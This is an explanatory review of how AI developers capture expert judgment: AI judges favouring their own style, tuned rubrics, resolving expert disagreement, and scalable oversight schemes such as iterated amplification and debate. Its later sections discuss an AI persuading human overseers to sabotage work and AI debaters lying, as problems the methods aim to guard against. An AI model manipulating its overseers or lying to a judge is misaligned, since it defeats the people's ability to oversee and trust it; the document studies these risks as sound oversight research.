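Cho and colleagues also tried general tips on responding to students' mistakes, taken from two university web pages. GPT-4o's replies scored about as well overall with either set of tips as with the eight-step guidance. Replies written with the guidance scored higher on usefulness, by 0.4 points over one set of tips and 0.6 over the other, so GPT-4o may have learned something specific to maths teaching from the exchanges. But replies written with one set of tips scored higher on caring, which had accounted for most of the guidance's lead over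 the interviews.

### Better than the experts, according to GPT-4o

GPT-4o wrote the guidance, used it and graded the results. It scored its own replies 0.68 points above the expert teachers' when it had the best guidance, and only 0.04 points below when it had none.

GPT-4o's replies may really have been better. A linear model of an expert can outperform her by applying her own standard more consistently, and GPT-4o's replies did vary less in quality than the teachers'. Alternatively, GPT-4o may give higher scores to replies that sound like its own. A teacher who writes one short, well-chosen question may then score lower than a model that also praises the pupil and explains the concept.

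To address this problem, Cho and colleagues had another model, Grok 4 Fast, regrade the replies, and they repeated the first test using two Claude models throughout. The eight-step approach beat the interview framework each time. With the older and weaker Claude 3 Haiku, however, the interview framework and the teachers' own replies both scored higher than anything based on the model's guidance. Agreement among the stronger models is only mildly reassuring, because they may favor the same kinds of replies.

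They also asked eight undergraduates and PhD students with maths tutoring experience to grade 40 replies. The tutors' average scores had a rank correlation of 0.71 with GPT-4o's (1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship). The correlation was 0.79 for caring but only 0.54 for usefulness, which arguably matters most to a pupil struggling with subtraction. The replies came from seven sources, and about six from each is too few to show whether the tutors would also have rated GPT-4o's replies above the expert teachers'. The study did not measure whether pupils learned more.

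If GPT-4o's replies really are better than the teachers', the paper's claim has a different problem. Guidance that captured the teachers' judgment should produce replies like theirs, and a higher score doesn't show that the replies are alike. The guidance could be good teaching advice without describing what these teachers know.

### Rubrics tuned to favour expert writing

There is separate evidence that AI judges undervalue expert work. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, a study from Meta, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) took well-written research papers, removed one section from each, and had AI models write a replacement of similar length. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol which version was better, and the judges preferred the AI's section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. When the judges used rubrics that GPT-5.6 had written for each paper,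 the AI's section won every time.

Li and colleagues assumed that the human originals were better and looked for rubrics that scored them higher. One model followed a set of instructions to write a rubric for each missing section, and a judge used it to score both the original and the AI's version. Another model then rewrote the instructions, based on the cases where the originals had lost, to raise the originals' scores relative to the AI's. The researchers tuned the instructions on eight papers and tested them on five others. Over the rounds of rewriting, the originals' average score on those five rose from 3.4 to 5.0, while the AI's fell from 7.6 to 2.7.

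The early rubrics listed claims, methods and results that a section should mention, so the AI scored well by fitting a summary of the whole paper into each section. The human authors had left out details that belonged elsewhere. The tuned rubrics rewarded this and penalized accurate material that was in the wrong place. Knowing what to leave out is a plausible example of tacit knowledge, and an expert listing what a good section should contain could easily forget to mention it.

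The human evidence for this result is thin. In blind comparisons, the researchers preferred a model trained with the tuned rubrics to the same model before training by 16 to 2 on sections of their own papers, and by 19 to 1 on stories. These 38 judgments suggest that the rubrics contain useful advice. But the human originals won under the tuned rubrics because the researchers had tuned them to produce that result, and none of the 38 judgments was between AI writing and the originals. The judgments therefore don't show that it was right to reverse the AI judges' preference.

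The researchers also relied on an AI to choose the papers, using the 13 out of 400 that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 rated highest for writing quality. The same model wrote the rubrics and the competing sections, and judged the results. For stories, Li and colleagues had a more independent standard, since they used novels by Nobel and Pulitzer winners.

If the rubrics measure quality, they should favour better human writing, and the results fit this. Human sections outscored GPT-5.6's by 1.39 points when the paper had a high quality rating, 0.95 when it had a medium one and 0.37 when it had a low one. But even sections from low-rated papers beat GPT-5.6's, so the rubrics may partly reward writing that simply doesn't sound like an AI.

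A good rubric also needs a judge that can apply it. When four models judged stories using the same tuned rubrics, the three stronger models favoured the human originals, but the weaker Qwen3.5-27B favoured the AI's versions.

### Rubrics without the expert's verdicts

The system in *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) builds rubrics without expert verdicts. It writes five rubrics for a task and tests each criterion on answers from a strong AI model and a weak one. If four of five strong answers and one of three weak answers meet a criterion, its score is 0.80 − 0.33, or 0.47. The system keeps the rubric with the best average score, adds criteria for problems that rubric missed, and removes criteria that an evasive answer could meet or that weak answers meet noticeably more often than strong ones.

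Tkachenko and colleagues compared these rubrics with ones that experts had written for the same tasks. They used each set to rank eight answers per task, all from models that had not helped write the rubrics.

| Set of tasks | Rank correlation with experts' rubrics |
|---|---|
| Finance and law | 0.516 |
| Finance, consulting and physics | 0.424 |
| Health | 0.388 |
| Everyday consumer questions | 0.385 |
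| Average | 0.428 |

The next-best method averaged 0.393. A correlation of 0.428 is useful but far too low to replace the experts, and Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review the rubrics. The correlation was highest on the finance and law tasks, where the system also had experts' written reasoning to work from. Those tasks differ in other ways too, but the result fits the idea that strong models' answers lack some of what experts know.

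On a separate set of deliberately difficult comparisons, the rubrics agreed with human preferences only 59.8% of the time, even with pairs that had nearly equal scores excluded. The next-best method reached 59.3%, a difference well within the margin of error.

The main weakness is the assumption that the stronger model's answers are better. An editor may dislike a habit that gets worse as models improve, such as covering every possible point. The system would then treat the habit as a strength and could remove a criterion against it.

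### Is it the expert's rule?

A rule can predict an expert's verdicts even if she doesn't use it to reach them. Findeis and colleagues say that their rules only correlate with people's choices, and that several different lists of rules might explain the same choices equally well. Some of their lists included a preference for wordy answers, though the people who made the choices probably weren't trying to reward wordiness.

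A developer who wants to sort more answers of the same kind needs only a rule that predicts the expert's judgments well. But if the answers change, a rule that worked only because two cues usually occurred together can fail. Even a rule that nobody meant to follow can be worth finding, because it may reveal a bias in the data.

Suppose a model studies 300 choices an editor made between pairs of drafts and proposes that she prefers the shorter one. She may instead prefer drafts that stick to one argument. Focused drafts tend to be short, so the two rules make the same prediction for 270 of the 300 pairs. Even if one rule is right about all the other 30, its accuracy will be only 10 percentage points higher than the other's. There are three ways to find out which rule, if either, she follows.

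**New kinds of case.** A random sample of held-back pairs is a weak test because the shorter draft will still tend to be the more focused one. A better test uses a different type of draft, such as obituaries if the rule came from opinion pieces, or pairs chosen because the rules disagree. For example, the editor might compare a long draft that makes one argument with a short draft that makes three. If she picks the focused draft in 15 of 20 such pairs, the focus rule is probably closer to the truth. If she were choosing at random, there would be only about a 2% chance of her picking the focused draft at least 15 times.

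The studies above are only partial tests. Tkachenko and colleagues made a real change by using answers from newer models, but Cho and colleagues tested their guidance on more maths exchanges from the same collection.

**Edits that change one cue.** The developer can cut repeated phrases from a draft without touching the arguments, then ask the editor which version she prefers. In another draft, the developer can replace a side argument with more detail on the main one, keeping the length the same. If she prefers only the second kind of edit, length wasn't what mattered. If she prefers one version 70% of the time, about 50 edited pairs would give an 80% chance of showing that the preference isn't luck. A colleague should first check that each edit changes only one cue, because shortening a paragraph can easily make it clearer too.

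Researchers could easily settle what Cho and colleagues' guidance captured by adding "Good effort!" to some replies, leaving everything else unchanged, and asking expert teachers to choose between the versions with and without it. If the teachers had no preference but GPT-4o's scores went up, the gain in caring would reflect GPT-4o's standard rather than the teachers'.

**Whether the expert recognises the rule.** In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding* (2025), Sarah Schwettmann of the research organisation Transluce describes Docent, a tool that turns a loose description of an AI's behaviour into a detailed rubric, and suggests showing such rubrics to experts for feedback. This is sensible, but an expert's agreement is weak evidence that a rubric states the rule she follows, since people will even justify choices they never made. The developer can make the test harder by mixing the rule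 drawn from the editor's choices with rules drawn from other editors' choices and asking her to pick out her own.

Her failure to recognise a rule isn't conclusive either, since she may use the cue without being aware of it. But her objections can be valuable. One of Li and colleagues' tuned rubrics treats any mention of a paper's own method in its related-work section as a critical failure. Their own paper repeatedly breaks this rule, because its related-work sections explain how their methods differ from earlier ones. Many researchers would probably reject the rule as soon as they read it, even if it helped to separate the 13 chosen papers from AI writing.

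An expert may also recognise a rule as one she follows and realise that she shouldn't. The doctor who approves an outdated dose, for example, might realise this if she saw her habit written down.

The most valuable rule would predict new kinds of case and survive the edits, but the expert wouldn't recognise it. It might describe a cue she has used for years without knowing. To test this, the developer could teach the rule to novices and see whether their verdicts become more like hers, including on the cases she gets wrong. Biederman and Shiffrar's novices passed this test. After reading about the bead, they began to make the same mistakes as professional chick sexers. Cho and colleagues' novices got higher scores, but scores can't show whether they had begun to reply as the expert teachers would.

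## What should be done when experts disagree and none can say why?

Experts often disagree on the work developers give them, so a rule that reproduces one good editor's choices may not reproduce another's. Doctors regularly disagreed about whether an answer met a HealthBench criterion, and journal editors hardly agreed at all on which tier a research idea belonged to. The right response depends on why the experts disagree, but experts who can't explain their judgments can't compare reasons, so the developer has to work out the cause from their verdicts.

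### Five causes of disagreement

Suppose two doctors read the same AI answer about a child's fever, and only one flags it as dangerous. There are at least five possible explanations:

- One of them made a slip, such as clicking the wrong button.
- One of them noticed something the other missed, such as a wrong dose in the last line.
- The answer worried them equally, but one of them flags answers at a lower level of worry.
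- They want different things. One thinks an AI should never reassure a parent, and the other thinks needless trips to hospital do harm too.
- The case is ambiguous. The parent didn't give the child's age, so no amount of skill would settle whether the advice is safe.

Differences in threshold are easy to mistake for differences in judgment. Doctors A and B were about equally good at telling dangerous answers from sound ones, but B flagged more readily. A flagged 80 of 100 dangerous answers and 20 of 100 sound ones, while B flagged 95 and 50. If each answer makes the same impression on both doctors, B flags everything A flags, plus 15 more dangerous answers and 30 more sound ones. They then disagree on 45 of the 200 answers, or 22.5%, even though they would rank all 200 in the same order from most to least dangerous. If only 1% of the answers were dangerous, they would disagree on about 30%.

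Real doctors' impressions also differ. The table compares this case with the opposite extreme, in which the doctors' impressions are correlated only because they all depend on whether the answer is dangerous or sound.

| | Only A flags | Only B flags | Total disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same impressions, different thresholds | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| Unrelated impressions, different thresholds | 14 | 59 | 73 |
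| Unrelated impressions, both with A's threshold | 32 | 32 | 64 |

Lopsided disagreement therefore suggests different thresholds. *Statistical Tests for Replacing Human Decision Makers with Algorithms* (2023) models a diagnosis as a doctor comparing a private probability of illness with a cutoff, and points out that researchers usually see only the resulting yes or no. Asking doctors to rate each answer from 0 to 100 recovers much of the information that a yes or no leaves out. The developer can then choose one cutoff for everyone, based on how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm.

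### Three psychiatrists with different standards

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, had three psychiatrists rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health on eight five-point scales. The psychiatrists first practised together for 90 minutes, but differences between the responses still accounted for only 9% to 30% of the variation in scores, depending on the scale. They disagreed somewhat more about responses on suicide (an average deviation of 0.60 points) than about those on attention deficit disorder (0.46 points).

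The psychiatrists agreed least on whether a response made the AI's limits clear. Psychiatrist C gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2, including 163 of the 170 that Psychiatrist A had given a 4. In interviews afterwards, C said a response got a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy.

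Averaging a 4 and a 2 gives a 3, which represents neither standard. Experts can invent reasons after scoring, but C's scores fit the stated rule unusually well. The developer can therefore separate the factual question of whether a response says it comes from an AI, which anyone can check, from the policy question of whether it has to say so, which the developer should decide openly.

Jafari and colleagues also report a negative agreement score on this scale, −0.203, and take it to mean that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low. But a constant gap between raters is enough to make this measure negative, so the score doesn't show that the psychiatrists ranked the responses in opposite orders.

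### Eleven consultants, eleven models

If experts have different standards, a model's behaviour depends on whose labels the developer used. *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) measured the size of this effect. Eleven intensive-care consultants in Glasgow graded the same 60 patient records from A (relatively stable) to E (severely unstable), using six measurements such as heart rate and adrenaline dose. The researchers trained a separate model on each consultant's grades, then ran all 11 models on 2,600 records from another database. Half of these records came from the hour before a patient left intensive care alive, and half from the hour before a patient died.

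Agreement on the Glasgow records was 0.383, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the new records, agreement between the models was 0.236, and pairs of models ranged from −0.01 to 0.48. The models agreed more about patients who were about to die (0.267) than about those who were about to leave (0.174).

Some of this disagreement probably arose because the consultants used different thresholds for the grades. One consultant gave 6 of the 60 patients an E and 2 a C, while another gave 1 an E and 22 a C. Their models differed in the same way, giving an E to 11.2% and 1.5% of the new records respectively. Both models reproduced their own consultant's grades fairly well, so careless labelling doesn't explain the difference.

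A majority vote didn't help. A model trained on the majority's grades scored only 0.254 out of 1 at giving an A to patients who left and an E to those who died. When Sylolypavan and colleagues took the vote only among consultants whose grades a model could learn well, the score rose to 0.438. They recommend checking how well a model can learn each expert's labels before combining them.

That advice is risky for experts with tacit knowledge. With 60 examples, a model can learn a simple rule but not a subtle one, so the expert with the subtlest judgement could look the most erratic. The scoring also favoured consultants who used A and E freely, because it counted every B, C or D as wrong. When the researchers used five hours of data per patient and less extreme cutoffs, the selective vote was only slightly better than the ordinary one. Showing experts some cases again is a fairer test of their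 consistency.

### Working out whom to believe

Averaging and voting work when experts' errors are mostly random. In *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), 8 to 10 experts rated each simulated counselling session. On four of the scales, a single expert's ratings had a reliability of only 0.20 to 0.26, but the averaged ratings reached roughly 0.79 to 0.84. On a fifth scale, about handling a client's resistance, even the averaged ratings reached only 0.30. The simulated clients hardly resisted, so the experts had little to judge.

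A plain vote gives the worst expert as much weight as the best. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates each expert's reliability from the verdicts alone. Suppose Doctors X, Y and Z each judge the same 200 AI answers, and nobody knows which answers are dangerous.

| Who flagged the answer | Answers | Majority verdict | Dawid-Skene: chance it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
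| X, Y and Z | 47 | Dangerous | 99% |
| X and Y | 21 | Dangerous | 95% |
| X and Z | 21 | Dangerous | 95% |
| Y and Z | 11 | Dangerous | 22% |
| Only X | 11 | Sound | 78% |
| Only Y | 21 | Sound | 5% |
| Only Z | 21 | Sound | 5% |
| Nobody | 47 | Sound | 1% |

The last column comes from four steps:

1. The software treats the majority verdict as the truth for now, which makes 100 answers dangerous and 100 sound.
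2. It scores each doctor against that. X flagged 89 of the dangerous answers and 11 of the sound ones. Y and Z each flagged 79 and 21.
3. It uses these rates to recalculate the chance that each answer is dangerous. If an answer that only X flagged is dangerous, X was right and the other two missed it, which has a probability of 0.89 × 0.21 × 0.21, or 0.039. If it is sound, the probability is 0.11 × 0.79 × 0.79, or 0.069. The chance that it is dangerous is therefore 0.039 ÷ (0.039 + 0.069), or 36%.
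4. It goes back to step 2 with these chances in place of the majority verdict, and repeats until the numbers settle.

In the end, the software estimates that X flags 95% of dangerous answers and 5% of sound ones, while Y and Z each flag 70% of dangerous answers and 30% of sound ones. It therefore accepts X's judgment even when Y and Z both disagree with her. The evidence for trusting X is that she agrees with each of the others on 68% of the answers, while they agree with each other on only 58%.

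The method assumes that the doctors' mistakes are unrelated. Suppose Y and Z trained together and always make the same mistakes, but are as accurate as before. They agree with each other on every answer and with X on 68%. The software then estimates that Y and Z are never wrong and that X, the best of the three, is right only 68% of the time. It marks as sound the 32 answers that only X flagged, although almost 90% of them are dangerous. Adding more doctors from the same school would make this worse. Including some answers with known outcomes, and fixing their status in step 1, would reveal the problem.

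Experts can also be good at one part of a task and bad at another. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022) point out in *The Expertise Problem* that leading RLHF methods treated all feedback as equally reliable. A developer could estimate each doctor's rates separately for drug doses, emergencies and distressed patients, then send each answer to the doctors best at that subject. But this takes many more verdicts, since 200 answers spread over ten subjects leave only 20 for each.

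A low reliability estimate isn't always the expert's fault. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (2021), which estimates trainers' reliability as their feedback arrives, notes that the developer may have set up the task in a way that doesn't match what the trainers want.

### What discussion settles

Experts can also talk through their disagreements. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017), three retina specialists graded photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes, first alone and then together until they agreed. Compared with the final grades, each specialist alone caught between 74% and 82% of the moderate or worse cases. A majority vote would have caught 88%, and the other 12% were identified only through discussion.

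This comparison favours discussion, because discussion produced the final grades. But the mistakes it corrected seem real. Krause and colleagues also compared the final grades with the majority vote of three general ophthalmologists, and a retina specialist reviewed the 193 differences. The most common causes were tiny bulges in blood vessels that the ophthalmologists had missed (36%) and marks such as dust on the lens (20%). People can usually settle disagreements like these by pointing to what they see.

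Discussion also showed that the specialists had been using different rules. Some had been referring patients with fatty deposits up to two disc diameters from the centre of the retina, while the protocol's limit was one. In other cases the official definitions were too vague to separate moderate disease from severe, so the panel agreed on more precise ones. That made the panel consistent, but another panel might have chosen a different boundary.

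Developers need to do this for only some cases. Krause and colleagues trained their model on 1.6 million images with ordinary grades, and used the specialists' agreed grades only for the 3,737 images they tuned it on and the 1,958 they tested it on.

Discussion resolved less disagreement in a study of sleep recordings. In *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019) put 36 sleep technologists into panels of three to sort 30-second stretches of recording into five stages. Panel members disagreed on 4,543 of 10,349 stretches. They then took turns reviewing these and had to cite a guideline rule for each decision. After three rounds, 37% of the disputes remained.

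The disputes that lasted were mostly about whether the recording contained a particular feature, especially slow brain waves. Panels whose members viewed the recording through different signal filters also disagreed more and settled fewer disputes. In an early face-to-face session, changing the display was sometimes enough to produce agreement.

There is some evidence that the more articulate expert can prevail. In that face-to-face session with three technologists, the discussion occasionally favoured whoever was most dominant or seemed most expert. Skill at arguing still appeared to matter over video. Schaekermann and colleagues therefore hid the experts' identities and had them write instead of talk, but didn't measure whether this removed the advantage. Having to cite a rule could even put someone who sees what is wrong but can't name it at a greater disadvantage, although the form included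 an option for cases that no rule covered.

As with written reasons, a developer should save each expert's verdict before any discussion and check whether experts who change their minds usually become more accurate. If they usually move towards the most persuasive speaker whether or not that person is right, the developer should use the original verdicts.

Panels seem to lose little quality when they discuss cases in writing instead of in person. Ali, Basham and colleagues (2019), in *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy*, found that panels working remotely through software reached nearly the same grades as a panel that met in person, and took fewer rounds when they had a list of features to grade. Other people can also learn from the written arguments. In *Expert Discussions Improve Comprehension of Difficult Cases in Medical Image Assessment* (2020), eye-care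 workers understood the reasons for a diagnosis better after reading specialists' discussions than after only seeing which of their own answers were wrong.

### Keeping the disagreement

Some disagreements are worth keeping. If 3 of 10 dermatologists call a mole malignant, the majority label is "benign", and a model trained on that label learns nothing about the other three. A label distribution records the split as 30% malignant and 70% benign. If the model predicts a probability p that the mole is malignant, its training loss is:

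loss = −0.3 × ln(p) − 0.7 × ln(1 − p)

The loss is lowest, at 0.61, when p is 0.3, and rises to 1.39 when p is 0.01. The model therefore learns to predict how dermatologists would split, which can differ from the chance of cancer because the three may have spotted something the other seven missed.

Disagreement also limits what developers can learn from a test score. Stutz and colleagues studied this problem in dermatology, and *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) offers an explanation. If 90% of experts favour one diagnosis, a new expert will match the majority label about 90% of the time. If experts are evenly split between two diagnoses, chance determines which one gets the majority on a panel, and a new expert will match it about half the time, as a coin flip would. A model that scores 60% on such cases isn't necessarily bad. Developers should report results separately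 for cases where the experts agreed and cases where they didn't.

They should also record who gave which verdict. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) set out to compare AI models with individual dermatologists, but had to reconstruct each dermatologist's diagnoses because of how the public labels were structured. This worked for only 78 of 318 suitable cases, and those 78 were more contested than the rest.

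When experts differ in values, a developer can model each of them and decide openly how much say each should have. In Gordon, Patel and colleagues' *Jury Learning* (2022), the developer chooses how many seats on an imaginary jury go to each kind of person in the dataset. The software repeatedly draws jurors to match, predicts how each would judge the new case and averages their verdicts. The jury's decision is the median of these averages. If the dataset included enough psychiatrists, for example, a developer could give four of twelve seats to those who insist on an explicit AI disclaimer, then see which decisions change if they get eight. The method provides no basis for choosing between four and eight. It also needs enough verdicts from each person to predict the next one, and the predictions could be wrong in the unusual cases where a real juror would be most useful.

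### Asking experts what others will say

Sometimes a minority is right because it knows something that most people don't. Experts who can't explain what they know may still be able to predict that others will disagree with them. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) uses these predictions to choose the "surprisingly popular" answer, which is the one that is more popular than people expected.

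Suppose 20 doctors judge an AI answer that recommends an outdated dose. Fourteen pass it and expect 90% of the group to do the same. The six who flag it know the research is recent, so they expect 70% to pass it.

- Average prediction for "pass": (14 × 90% + 6 × 70%) ÷ 20 = 84%. The actual share is 70%.
- Average prediction for "flag": 16%. The actual share is 30%.

"Flag" lost the vote 14 to 6, but the rule chooses it because it got more votes than expected. The rule works here because doctors who know about the research can imagine not knowing about it, while the others don't know there is research they have missed. If none of the 20 doctors had read the research, the rule couldn't have helped.

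Across 490 questions, Prelec and colleagues' rule made 21% fewer errors than majority voting. In one set of questions, 25 dermatologists judged whether 80 skin lesions were benign or malignant, and biopsies supplied the correct answers. The rule agreed with the truth better than the other methods did in every set, though 80 lesions is a small test. It was especially useful with art dealers, who tend to assume that an unfamiliar work is cheap. The average dealer had a 30% chance of recognising that a $100,000 work was worth over $30,000, but a majority of the panel recognised this only 10% of the time. The rule corrected for this by, in effect, accepting a high price when only about 25% of the dealers voted for it.

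Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, found smaller gains when people predicted future events:

| Predictions | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular |
|---|---|---|
| Football, everyone | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| Football, best scorers on a knowledge test | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| US elections, everyone | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| US elections, self-described experts | 77.3% | 71.8% |
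| US elections, best scorers on a knowledge test | 79.6% | 82.7% |
| Basketball, mostly keen followers | 65.9% | 67.3% |

The rule did better in all three groups with demonstrated knowledge, but by only 1 to 3 percentage points. It did worse with people who merely called themselves experts. It may not suit panels of AI judges either, since *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) found it no better than majority voting when the voters were language models.

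The same predictions can also help a developer find good forecasters who have no track record. In *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd*, Martinie, Wilkening and Howe (2020) used them to weight people's forecasts. Their method outperformed existing ones on 500 yes-or-no problems.

A related method, the Bayesian truth serum, which Prelec published in 2004, scores each person instead of choosing an answer. It is meant to reward honesty when nobody can check the answers. One version of the score has two parts:

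- Answer score: ln(actual share who gave your answer ÷ average predicted share)
- Prediction score: the sum, over all answers, of actual share × ln(your predicted share ÷ actual share)

The average here is a geometric mean, which is 13.9% for "flag". Each doctor who flagged the outdated dose scores ln(30 ÷ 13.9), or 0.77, for the answer and 0 for a perfect prediction. Each doctor who passed it scores −0.18 for the answer and −0.15 for the prediction, a total of −0.33.

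In theory, each person maximises her expected score by answering honestly if everyone else does. This could help if experts have a reason to hide their real views, such as not wanting to contradict a senior colleague. It helps less if they are already trying their best. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) notes that the method also needs a large pool of people, because it compares predicted shares with actual shares. With three doctors, the share who flag an answer can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%.

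### Matching the method to the cause

| Cause of disagreement | How to recognise it | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Slips | An expert contradicts herself when she sees the case again | Average or vote, or use Dawid-Skene if some experts slip more than others |
| Different evidence noticed | An expert changes her mind when she sees what a colleague highlighted | Let experts compare highlights anonymously, or use the surprisingly popular rule with a large group |
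| Different thresholds | Most disagreements go the same way, and the experts rank cases similarly | Collect ratings and set one cutoff |
| Different values | The split follows a particular cue and survives discussion | Model the experts separately, and decide openly whose standard applies |
| Ambiguous case | Experts who are consistent elsewhere waver on this one | Get more information, or keep the label distribution |

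Using the wrong method can do harm. Dawid-Skene would treat a psychiatrist with unusual values as unreliable, and the surprisingly popular rule would select one answer as correct even though there may not be a correct one. Discussion might pressure a psychiatrist into a consensus they don't believe in.

Most sets of verdicts will contain several kinds of disagreement, so it makes sense to start with the checks that take the least of the experts' time. A developer can look for lopsided disagreement without asking the experts anything. Next, the developer can show each expert 50 disputed cases again, without saying they are repeats, and then show her what her colleagues highlighted. If she changes 10 verdicts on the second viewing and another 15 after seeing the highlights, the remaining 25 are in dispute for some other reason and are worth a longer interview.

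## Can methods that break a judgment into steps use such an expert?

So far, the experts have judged things they could take in as a whole, such as a mammogram, an essay or a medical answer. Some AI outputs are too long or technical for that. For example, no single person can properly check a 2,000-page city transport plan. Researchers have proposed breaking the judgment into steps that a person can manage, but this could waste the skill of an expert who judges well only when she sees the whole.

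### Building a hard answer from easier ones

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposes a method called iterated amplification. Suppose a city wants to know which of two transit designs is better.

1. A human expert splits the question into smaller ones, such as which design costs less, which is more useful to passengers and what could go wrong with each.
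2. Copies of an AI model answer the smaller questions.
3. The expert combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. Developers train the model to give that answer directly.
5. The expert uses copies of the improved model to help with harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

At first the model's answers are random, so the expert is effectively working alone, and the model learns to copy her answers to easy questions. After that, the expert working with copies of the model should always do slightly better than one copy alone, so the model can keep learning from their combined answers. To save her time, a second model learns to imitate how she splits questions and combines answers.

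The expert's standard for a good transit system is implicit in how she combines the answers, for example in how much disruption she would accept for faster service, so nobody has to define it. She can use tacit knowledge at this step, as long as she can see enough of the case.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five computational puzzles, such as finding the shortest route through a network of 64 points. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed only 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split questions and combine answers, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of examples. But Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't show whether people can break down real tasks, because a hand-written program took the place of the expert. Unlike the quality of an essay, which isn't the sum of the quality of its parts, the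 answers to these puzzles can be computed exactly from the answers to smaller questions. For example, the distance to a destination is one step plus the distance from there.

### Ten words at a time

In 2018, people began to disagree about how much the expert should see. William Saunders's *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* distinguished two kinds of overseer. A high-bandwidth overseer has between 15 minutes and a day to look at as much of the material as she can. A low-bandwidth overseer sees only very small pieces and passes the rest to other copies of herself without looking at it.

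In *Universality and security amplification*, Paul Christiano proposed breaking work into small pieces to protect against manipulation. A clever argument might convince an overseer to sabotage the work, and the same argument would also convince ten copies of her. If overseers see only short messages, researchers can search for the dangerous ones in advance. Christiano estimated that ten people could generate about 2 million test messages a year, and that a deliberate search would find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random testing. A year's work could therefore be worth 20 million to 2 billion random tests.

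He felt fairly safe assuming that a set of 100 million possible messages contained no attack, but unsafe assuming this of 10³⁰. Saunders calculated that these limits correspond to roughly 10 and 38 words of ordinary English, or 6 and 24 greyscale pixels. With so few possible inputs, researchers could in principle record the overseer's response to each one and replace her with the list. An editor limited to messages this short could say that a phrase is clumsy but not that a chapter drags.

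Wei Dai gave the example of a translator who has learned from thousands of sentences and can use what she knows only by reading a sentence and translating it. If each copy of her sees only a few words, none of them can use her full skill.

Christiano agreed that translations would get worse, and that after enough splitting the system might know no French and be able to suggest only consulting a dictionary. He still wanted to break tasks down and have the AI learn what it had lost from outside sources, including human translators. Dai replied that the same dilemma would recur, because large pieces from outside could carry an attack and small ones would leave out what the translator knows.

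### A tree of questions about meaning

Christiano also thought that small pieces could achieve more than Dai expected. The overseers wouldn't need to reproduce what happens in a translator's head. They could work out what the text means and then express that meaning in the other language, by asking questions such as these:

- What could this phrase mean?
- Is it an idiom?
- If it follows a grammatical rule, how does its meaning depend on its parts?
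- Where else do similar constructions appear, and would this meaning fit there?

Each question leads to others, forming a tree. Dai tested the idea with an ambiguous sentence about some of the undisciplined children in a class, who couldn't sit still for long. Christiano split it after "class", listed possible meanings for each half, and asked how plausible each combination was. This produced the obvious reading. Christiano thought the system might need a very large database search to find the other reading Dai had in mind, in which undisciplined children tended to be restless, whereas a fluent reader may notice both readings at once.

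The tree also relies on knowledge of linguistics, which may be harder for a model to learn than translation itself. Christiano agreed that this was a general limit on the method.

Dai also objected that nobody could trace a mistake through such a tree. If a customer sends back a bad translation, ordinary training adjusts every part of a neural network according to its share of the error. In the tree, one large branch may have estimated how likely the first meaning was and another how likely the second was, and it isn't clear which of their hundreds of small answers to change. A programmer debugging translation software can look at an intermediate result and sense that it is wrong, but overseers who see only fragments can't.

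Saunders suggested starting from the correct translation and asking, for each question, which of the answers below it would have to change. Dai pointed out that any of several changes might repair the result. Instead of making repairs this way, Christiano expected to add the failure to a store of past experience and rely on the system to consult it next time.

None of them tested these ideas, but Dai's objection seems strong for tacit judgments because the tree may contain no wrong answer to find. Every overseer could give the most sensible answer to her small question, and the translation could still miss a joke that depends on the first and last words together.

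### Passing judgment through assistants

A participant writing as zhukeepa raised a related worry, that an expert's understanding would be distorted as it passed through well-meaning assistants who didn't share it. One example was a socially awkward friend who goes on dates with clever replies written on slips of paper and reads from them. Telling him to stop is easy, but it is much harder to explain what is wrong in a way that would also keep him from making similar mistakes.

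Christiano replied that such examples are good evidence that people have a lot of implicit knowledge, but that an AI doesn't need to generalize like a human to be safe. He wanted an AI that tries to do what its user wants and leaves the user in control. Such an AI could still make mistakes because it didn't understand something, but he expected subtle mistakes of this kind to rarely cause a catastrophe. Dai was less confident, since working out what a user wants may depend on tacit skill as much as translation does.

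Christiano may be right about safety, but his reply doesn't help a developer who wants an AI to learn an editor's judgment of good writing. An AI that writes dull essays but accepts correction is safe in his sense. The developer still has to teach it the editor's standard, and a chain of assistants is a poor way to do that.

### How debate works

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) propose having two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Each states an answer, they take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which gave more true and useful information. Developers train both to win. The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie. If it is, honesty is the best strategy, and developers can eventually use the answers without holding the debates.

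A debate can be short even if the full argument is enormous. Suppose an AI called Alice says that there are 78,499 prime numbers below a million, which is one too many. Her opponent, Bob, asks how many are in each half of the range. She has to lie about at least one half for the total to add up, and Bob says which half he disputes. They split that half the same way, and after about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check some additions and whether that number is prime.

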